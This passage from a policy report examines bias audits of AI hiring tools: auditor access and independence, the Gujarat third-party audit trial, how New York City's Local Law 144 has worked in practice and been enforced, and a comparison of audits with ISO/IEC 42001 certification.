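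The rules of the audit affect how much data a company has reason to share. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial, with a presumption and a burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies until the data prove otherwise, the company gains by handing over less, because a small sample often misses a real gap. Under the opposite presumption, the company has to supply enough data to prove that the tool complies. Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144 specifies neither the presumption nor the period the data must cover.

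Training data and documents help an auditor decide what to test, though they can't settle how a tool behaves, because developers can build many different models from the same data. At the supermarket chain, an auditor might learn from them that the screener was trained on past managers' ratings, which would make label bias a serious possibility. Data and documents are also the main evidence of what the developers intended and whether they were careful. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose formula for ranking posts around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula early on could have asked the company to justify it.

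With access to a model's internals, an auditor can calculate how the model's score responds to small changes in the input and use this to search for failures systematically. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. The auditor can also train a simple classifier to look for particular information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample answers.

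An auditor could use the same test to look for information about an applicant's sex. The screener calculates its scores from its internal values, so if these contained no information about sex, men and women would receive the same distribution of scores. In practice, most résumés contain clues to the applicant's sex, and the classifier will usually find some. This does not show that the screener uses them. If the classifier finds none, it may simply have been too weak. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

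Cen and Alur, who cite Casper and colleagues' paper, agree that black-box access is not always enough. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, and that large-scale audits can't be tailored to every system. The two papers also focus on different problems. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples are rare but dangerous failures, where a single case matters, whereas most bias criteria concern rates over many applicants. For those criteria, full records and the ability to query the tool will usually be enough. An auditor has a stronger case for seeing the internals when nobody can explain an observed gap. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to disclose their level of access and their methods, which takes almost no effort and would improve any bias audit.

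### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and a leak could help competitors or people looking for weaknesses to exploit. The law recognises some of these interests. California's privacy act, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and European data protection law requires regulators to use personal data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate. Applicants also have an interest in limiting access, since an auditor's file may combine their résumés with their race and sex.

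The weight secrecy deserves depends on what the auditor requests. The number of men and women who advanced reveals almost nothing about how a screener works, while a copy of the model reveals nearly everything. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's position is reasonable for measuring selection rates, but not for finding the cause of a gap between them.

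Auditors can also examine sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends analyses to the company's computers and receives only the results. In one version, the auditor first develops the tests on a mock model and mock data.
- **Physical.** The auditor works at the company's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
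- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules penalise auditors who disclose secrets, as they do in finance.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one such existing arrangement, in which the US standards agency NIST tests companies' face recognition models through a special software interface that protects the models. Casper and colleagues think that good safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that a company's own employees pose. But they warn that an auditor without a copy of a model may still be able to reconstruct it from certain results, and that researchers have not yet worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure.

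Raji and colleagues warn that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups, and cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Auditing an impact ratio takes far less work than auditing a company's accounts, so cost is mainly a reason to keep the criteria narrow and inspect the model only when necessary.

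### Four conditions of independence

People often call an auditor "independent" without specifying from what. Four conditions matter, and an auditor can meet some and fail others:

- **No part in building the tool.** The auditor is not judging their own work.
- **No financial stake.** The auditor earns the same, now and in future, whatever the finding.
- **Control over method.** The auditor chooses the questions, data, tests and timing.
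- **Freedom to publish.** The company can correct factual errors but can't edit or suppress the findings.

Local Law 144's independence rule deals with involvement in the tool and with financial interests, but not with who may edit the auditor's report. Three common arrangements compare as follows:

| | Audit paid for by the vendor | Academic research under a data agreement | Inspection by a regulator |
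|---|---|---|---|
| No part in building the tool | Usually met | Usually met | Usually met |
| No financial stake | Weak, because the vendor can hire someone else next year | Usually met, though researchers may want to keep their access | Usually met |
| Control over method | Often shared with the vendor | Researchers choose the analysis, but the company chooses what data to provide | Strong, within the regulator's legal powers |
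| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Subject to confidentiality rules |

Raji and colleagues criticise two audits in which the vendor had considerable influence. In the first, Wilson and colleagues' 2020 audit of pymetrics, the company funded the work and helped frame the questions, and a contract restricted what the auditors could share. In the second, the consulting firm ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled how the public heard about the results and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

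The pymetrics case suggests that who chooses an audit's questions can matter as much as whether the auditor answers them honestly. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics ran its own fairness check, but they did not examine how real applicants fared in each position. Bommasani and colleagues later did, and found adverse impact. This does not necessarily mean that pymetrics steered the earlier auditors away from the harder question, but a vendor that helps choose the questions has the opportunity to do so.

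Academic researchers can negotiate better terms. Under Bommasani and colleagues' agreement, pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research, although the researchers had to keep proprietary information confidential and their access ended in December 2025. The main weakness of such agreements is that a company can refuse them. A company that agrees may still provide unusable data. Raji and colleagues describe a collaboration between social scientists and Facebook that one participant called "the most frustrating thing I've been involved in, in my life". The social scientists received incomplete data, after delays, without a clear guide to what the variables meant.

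A regulator with the power to demand records does not depend on the company's goodwill and can arrive unannounced. Timing matters. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the hospitals as cleaner during periods when inspections took place. But a public body can be independent and still miss the problem. For years, NIST's regular face recognition tests did not compare demographic groups, so the agency missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It began comparing groups after outside researchers published an audit called *Gender Shades*. Regulators also lack staff. A 2022 bill in the US Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to help with this work.

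### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

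The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover the cost of taking the readings properly at most plants.
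3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of both groups' auditors:

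| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over engineers' checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles, but only 41 per cent did by the engineers' readings. The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance across all pollutants.

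Some firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new one. They apparently reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check. Better auditors choosing to work in the new system therefore does not explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or had their electricity cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times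 the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment compulsory, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules also required someone to double-check auditors' work.

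### How far the trial carries over

Bias audits of AI systems are open to the same conflict of interest as other third-party audits. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. Raji and colleagues found similar problems in other fields. For example, car owners who can choose their own inspector pick lenient ones. An AI vendor who pays for a bias audit and can change auditors the next year can also choose a lenient one.

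An auditor's impact ratio may be easier to check than a pollution measurement, because emissions vary from day to day while the supermarket chain's records for last year stay the same. A second auditor could recalculate a random fifth of all published ratios from the original logs, and any difference would need an explanation. A second audit wouldn't work as well for criteria that depend on judgement, such as whether a company assessed its risks rigorously, because two honest auditors may disagree.

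The reduction in pollution is much less likely to carry over to bias. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because an accurate report could lead to closure. Local Law 144 attaches no penalty to a low impact ratio, so independent auditors might make the published ratios more accurate without making any tool fairer. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, also stresses Gujarat's unique history of court-monitored regulation, which began after farmers sued the state in 1995 over waste in an irrigation canal. Few AI regulators start with similar pressure.

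Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the trial's first year, and a visit took about a day. An auditor may need weeks to understand a complicated hiring system, and much of that work would be lost if a different auditor took over every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A city could do this for bias audits by collecting vendors' fees in a common fund, assigning each vendor an auditor for perhaps three years, and paying the auditor from the fund.

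### Accrediting and protecting auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2023 survey of the field, catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out algorithmic audits or do closely related work. It warns that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify claims that a product has been audited. Accreditation is one response, and every scheme in Raji and colleagues' survey that lets the audited party select and pay its auditor requires some form of it.

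Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite being certified, which is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone. The evidence for training is stronger. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence on government licensing is mixed, and Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body because licensing could reduce the supply of auditors.

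They also propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company, and many people think this contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. A board for AI audits could set standards, discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. It could also require companies to change auditors regularly, but the evidence for this is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but lacks the old one's knowledge of the company.

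Making auditors legally liable for false assurance could also discourage careless audits. Lam and colleagues list this among the possible safeguards, and note that auditors face uncertain liability while no standard procedures exist. Liability would probably work better once a board had published standards, because a court could then check whether the auditor had followed them. Without standards, the threat of a lawsuit might drive away careful auditors as well as careless ones.

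Auditors whom the company did not hire need protection more than they need discipline. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and the German group AlgorithmWatch said Instagram had threatened it with legal action. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* reports that some companies have also used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when auditors are protected from liability, and that auditors who sell a company's information or ignore privacy rules should lose their credentials.

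Legal protection helps outsiders who can already query a system, but it doesn't give them access to the company's records. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives academic researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Raji and colleagues want similar rights for journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics may choose questions for their novelty rather than their importance to the people affected. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues again called for new ways to research hiring algorithms independently. Giving more groups access would increase the privacy risk, but a board could vet auditors and let them analyse records on a secure system without copying the data.

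Finally, audits need to reach the people who could use them. *Change From the Outside*, an Algorithmic Justice League paper by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini, recommends mandatory disclosure and a system for reporting harmful incidents, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Raji and colleagues propose a public register containing at least a summary of every audit, but accept that some details may have to stay confidential. The US board that oversees financial auditors offers one compromise by keeping the faults it finds at an audit firm private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Faults in a bias auditor's procedures could be handled the same way, but the impact ratios should be public from the start, because a later correction doesn't help an applicant who has already been rejected.

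## New York City's audit law in practice

Local Law 144 relies on disclosure. An employer that uses a covered tool must post a summary of the tool's audit and tell candidates about the tool, so that people can decide whether to apply and employers have a reason to choose fairer software. The city began enforcing these duties in July 2023. It keeps no public register of audits, so anyone counting the employers that have complied has to search their websites one at a time.

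Wright and colleagues organised such a search in the law's first months for *Null Compliance* (2024), with 155 students investigating 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). The researchers considered these rates surprisingly low, given how many employers reportedly use such software. The students may have missed some documents, because employers posted them in many different places on their websites, and the law lets employers send the notice by email or post instead of publishing it.

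### Null compliance

It doesn't follow that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might:

- use no automated hiring tool;
- use one, but have decided that the law does not cover it;
- have posted the audit where applicants are unlikely to find it;
- never have heard of the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have audited the tool and kept the results private to avoid legal trouble.

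An employer that uses a covered tool must publish a bias audit, while an employer that doesn't use one has no audit to publish. If an employer's website shows no audit, the employer may be obeying the law or breaking it, and the public can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

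Much of the uncertainty comes from the rule that a tool is covered only if the employer gives its output decisive weight. Two supermarket chains could use the same résumé screener, and only the one that treats the score as its main criterion would need an audit. Each chain decides for itself whether it needs one, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. A chain could also write a policy telling recruiters to weigh the score equally with other factors. If recruiters still interviewed whoever scored highest, nobody outside the company would know.

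Employers also have financial reasons to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, assuming one $1,500 violation a day, but they found the law unclear on whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. No federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for what they disclose in a local audit. A cautious employer may therefore prefer not to commission the audit, which researchers who study regulation call deliberate ignorance.

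These incentives make the published results hard to interpret. The reports in Wright and colleagues' study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of them were above 0.8. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain this. Suppose 40 employers each audit one tool, and 20 find a ratio below 0.8. If 15 of those 20 keep the report private, or reduce the tool's official role so that the law no longer applies, the public sees 25 reports. Only 5 of these, or 20 per cent, contain a low ratio, although half of the 40 tools have one. Nobody knows how many audits employers have withheld.

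### The auditors' experience

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors about the law. Gerchick and colleagues, summarising those interviews, report that auditors often had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. The law's design makes this likely because it puts the duties on employers, most of whom rent their tools. Wright and colleagues point out that typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. An auditor who wants to explain a low ratio therefore depends on the vendor to help voluntarily, since vendors have no duties under the law.

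The auditors also feared that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick favourable data and still comply.

Before the law took effect, employers, auditors, civil society groups and DCWP, the city's enforcement agency, disagreed about what to require of an independent auditor and which tools to cover. Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments on the draft rules and conclude that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, pregnancy and age. The final rule excludes auditors with certain ties to the tool or its vendor but sets no test of competence, so in practice an auditor is any sufficiently independent firm that an employer or vendor hires. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 such firms in the law's first 16 months. Three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than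 half of the reports, so their practices largely determined what a New York bias audit looked like.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work. They read employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and searched auditors' websites. They also compared lists with other researchers and changed their search terms as they learned how employers worded the reports. Finding one report on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more.

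The final sample was 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, had published an audit. By one industry estimate, more than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many companies should have published an audit.

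Some reports disappeared during the search. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they dropped it from the dataset.

The researchers report some results as shares of the 44 reports and others as shares of the 116 audits:

| Finding | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
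| Used historical data | 75% | Reports |
| Used test data | 16% | Reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% | Reports |
| No date of first use found | 86% | Audits |
| Job or position unclear | 62% | Audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | Audits |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Audits |

Only about seven reports used test data, and some of that data had no visible connection to the tool. In some audits, the applicants were invented and their scores came from a standard random number function. If the supermarket chain's auditor gave random scores to 1,000 imaginary men and 1,000 imaginary women, about half of each group would score above the median, and the lower rate would nearly always be more than 0.9 times the higher one. The result would be the same even if the real screener rejected every woman. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection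 rate for every group.

Historical data come from real applicants, but auditors may pool the records of many employers. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling hides differences between jobs, as the pymetrics case showed, and the choices of individual employers, who can set different cutoffs in the same software.

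Pooling may also explain the repeated results that Gerchick and colleagues call *silent duplicates*. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, though someone reading only one of them could not have known. Other reports repeated their own figures under several cutoffs. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned HireVue. The practice may be legal, since several employers can share an audit based on pooled data. But a reader who sees good results from four companies may count the same evidence four times.

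Under the rule, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose Native American women advance at the supermarket chain at a rate of 0.60 but make up only 1 per cent of applicants. An auditor might decide that the group is too small to serve as the comparison, use the next-highest rate of 0.50, and still report a ratio of 1.20 for Native American women. As in Harver's report, the choice of comparison group can determine whether another group's ratio falls below 0.8.

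In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool that stays in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or published a successor that the researchers missed. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous year's report.

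### How many audits showed a low ratio

The finding that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8 is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96 per cent of ratios were above that level, because an audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). The close match is partly luck, since ratios in the same audit are related and the two studies used different sets of reports, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

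For the same reason, the 53 per cent does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios probably belong to small groups, whose rates vary a lot by chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each audit's results by sex, by race and by combination as separate sets, 23 per cent of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41 per cent of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern. The 41 per cent is a reason to look more closely at those tools, but it is weaker evidence of racial bias than it sounds, because most of the categories are non-white and many are small.

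Missing data add to the uncertainty, since many of the ratios reported as above 0.8 could actually have been lower. The audits therefore don't establish whether hiring software is generally biased.

### What companies told the public

Vendors, employers and auditors often described the results much more confidently. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not state whether any applicants' race or sex was missing. It also seemed to omit the number of applicants in each group, without which a reader can't tell whether the ratios are based on very few people.

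Another audit came with a dashboard that coloured results green, yellow or red. Every result for the tool was green, meaning "clear". A customer choosing software would naturally think the ratings described how the tool treats applicants, but the audit used only test data and no applicants' results.

One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no failing grade on any point in this auditor's published audits. Its clients may have had good tools, the standards may have been easy to meet, or clients with failing grades may not have published their audits.

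An employer can comply fully with the law even if its ratios are terrible, and can breach it even if its hiring software has no bias. Some news outlets added to the misunderstanding when enforcement began by reporting that companies would now have to prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt also describe the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in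 Gerchick and colleagues' collection and stands to gain if the city enforces the law more strictly. The two accounts agree on the main findings.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors who conducted them, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law.

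The gap between 1 and 17 is still large, and the state's auditors found a likely reason. DCWP had a formal workbook for judging violations and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but it used neither when it reviewed the companies. The auditors presumed that the same failures affected DCWP's work beyond these 32 cases.

Another weakness of the sample was that the names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. Although DCWP's review could find badly done audits, it would therefore miss any employer that used a covered tool and had published nothing.

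DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers and received hardly any. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga testified to the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, but she gave no figure (Mayuga, 2025). Timko and Schmidt describe the volume as "extremely low". Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

The low number of complaints is not reassuring, because people with reason to complain could not easily do so. When the state's auditors called 311, the city's information line, with complaints about automated hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Instructions on the website were also unclear. Applicants are also unlikely to know there is a tool to complain about, since so few employers appear to give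 notice.

Mayuga said the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", and that the previous city administration had given it a new kind of law to enforce without new resources. The department had held hearings and roundtables, taken advice on its rules and favoured what Mayuga called an "education-first approach". That is a reasonable way to begin with a new law, but the department still described its work this way two years after enforcement started.

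In its response to the state, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, proper records, technical advice on audits, and monitoring of the yearly requirement. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state's auditors had identified, though it might look into some.

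### Enforcement in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and put a much more aggressive regulator in charge of DCWP, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was telling businesses that the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advising them to inventory their automated hiring tools.

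The department's early priorities were in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes two executive orders from the mayor's first day, one on hidden fees and one on subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In April 2026, Levine's *Remarks as Prepared* listed recent successes, none of which involved a bias audit. They included almost $5 million recovered from three delivery companies that had underpaid workers and nearly $2 million for workers whose scheduling rights employers had violated.

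Levine also told the audience to reject the idea that disclosure is the answer to large imbalances of power. The speech was mainly about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, but the argument also applies to Local Law 144 because it is a disclosure law. Levine prefers rules such as a minimum pay rate, which an agency can enforce by comparing what a company paid with what it owed. DCWP cannot make a similar comparison for impact ratios because the law sets no minimum ratio. A commissioner with these views might enforce the audit law more strictly or prefer that the city replace it.

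In the autumn, Levine set out the administration's AI strategy, which emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

The city appears to have imposed no penalties under Local Law 144 and made no amendments to its rule since the state's audit. Timko and Schmidt mention "rare" enforcement actions during the audit period, but in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of none, which suggests that the department took some steps out of public view. In August 2026, the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed 5 July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

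The audit requirement may have had more effect through employers' lawyers. DLA Piper advised employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law, and to consider having their lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege. That could lead to better audits, but privilege would also help keep the lawyers' findings from applicants and regulators.

### Explaining the weak results

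There are three possible explanations for these results: the law covers too few tools, its criteria are too vague, and the city has hardly enforced it. All three could be true, but they predict different things and call for different remedies.

The narrow scope could explain why so few audits exist. That explanation fits the wording of the rule, the lobbying that Groves and colleagues describe, and the fact that two employers using the same software can have different duties. Weak enforcement could explain the shortage just as well, since an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to pay for an audit. The counts from Wright and colleagues and from Gerchick and colleagues fit both explanations. DCWP's statement that it sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance doesn't settle the question, because the department had not looked for evidence among employers that published nothing.

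A fairly simple inquiry could show how many employers with no published audit are covered by the law. DCWP could pick 100 of them at random, ask what software they use to screen applicants and how much weight they give its output, and check the answers by interviewing recruiters. If the law covered almost none of them, the council would need to widen its definition, but if it covered many, the department would need to issue penalties. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed and rarely used. The recommendations that DCWP turned down included a process for finding violations without complaints.

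Vague criteria best explain the poor quality of the audits that do exist. The rule defines test data as any data that are not historical, so an auditor who uses random numbers can argue that they qualify. It also lets auditors leave out small groups, which led them to choose different comparison groups and report ratios above 1. Even if inspectors visited every employer in the city, they would have no clear basis for objecting to some of these practices, though they would have grounds to object to others, since the state's auditors counted problems with data and methods among the potential violations.

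The missing date of first use is the strongest evidence of weak enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date for 86 per cent of the audits. Neither narrow scope nor vague wording explains the omission, because an employer that publishes an audit under the law has, in most cases, accepted that the law applies, and the law clearly requires the date. The figure somewhat overstates the number of breaches, because vendors posted some of the audits themselves and the duty belongs to employers, who may have put the date on another page. But a regulator could check for a date in minutes, and this one had evidently not made employers supply it. The misrouted calls and the 17 potential violations are further evidence of weak enforcement.

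More enforcement would therefore mostly produce more audits of the present quality unless the criteria also improved. Changing only the criteria would improve a few dozen reports. Gerchick and colleagues propose that future laws require employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish every audit in one place and keep the old versions. People would then no longer have to search for audits, and employers could no longer replace them unnoticed. The requirement would not reach employers that consider their tools exempt unless the law also made them register the tools and explain how they use the output.

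## How an audit compares with certification

A New York bias audit ends when the auditor delivers the report. Nobody has to check later whether the figures still hold, and nobody routinely reviews the auditor's work. Certification is meant to provide both checks. A certifier, who must be a third party, formally attests that something meets specified requirements, usually for a set period and under surveillance.

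### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the vendor of the supermarket chain's résumé screener wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The certificate depends on six things:

1. **A standard.** ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish the requirements. They issue no certificates themselves.
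2. **A certification body.** The vendor hires a firm whose auditors review its documents, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
3. **An accreditor.** A national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.
4. **A period of validity.** Management system certificates normally last three years.
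5. **Surveillance.** The auditors return at least once a year and examine part of the system.
6. **Withdrawal.** If the vendor seriously or persistently breaks the requirements, or refuses a visit, the certification body suspends the certificate. It withdraws the certificate if the vendor does not put things right.

Any firm can print a certificate without an accreditor's approval, so a buyer should look for the accreditor's name as well as the certification body's.

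The vendor still chooses and pays the firm that judges it. Accreditation is supposed to keep that firm honest, but certified auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports. Lam and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, who calls the underlying problem a "regress of mistrust". People have to trust the auditor instead of the company, so they ask for someone to audit the auditor. An accreditor is one more party they have to trust. Publishing the counts partly addresses this problem, because readers can recalculate the rates themselves.

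| | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Accredited management system certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One tool's results over a past period | An organisation's policies and processes |
| Criteria | Prescribed calculations with no pass mark | Every applicable requirement of a standard |
| Outcome | Rates and ratios | A certificate, or none |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | An accreditor |
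| How long it lasts | An employer can rely on it for a year | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| After a bad result | The law requires no action | The holder must correct the fault or lose the certificate |
| What the public learns | Results by sex, race and ethnicity | Usually the holder's name, the standard and the scope |

Certification is stronger on nearly every row except the last. A rejected applicant will learn more about how the screener treats women from a New York summary than from the vendor's certificate. The applicant may also have to pay to read the certifier's criteria, since ISO sells its standards, whereas Lam and colleagues want audit criteria to be open to everyone.

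### Systems, products and people

Certification bodies can certify a management system, a product or a person, and a buyer who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion. A certificate for the vendor's management system covers how the company works. A certificate for the screener would cover the software itself, ideally a named version of it. A certificate for a staff member who passes an exam in AI ethics covers what that person knows.

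All three exist for AI. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes the engineering body's programme, which assesses AI systems against ethical criteria, including algorithmic bias, and certifies professionals. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) that European standards bodies have published EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Lam and colleagues want bias auditors to be "trained and accredited". Standards bodies would call this certification of persons, since accreditors assess organisations. Certification does not rule out a poor audit by a certified auditor or a biased screener from a certified vendor.

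ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids certificate holders to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms. The vendor therefore may not put the mark on the screener's login page, though it may mention its certificate in a description of the company.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows about bias

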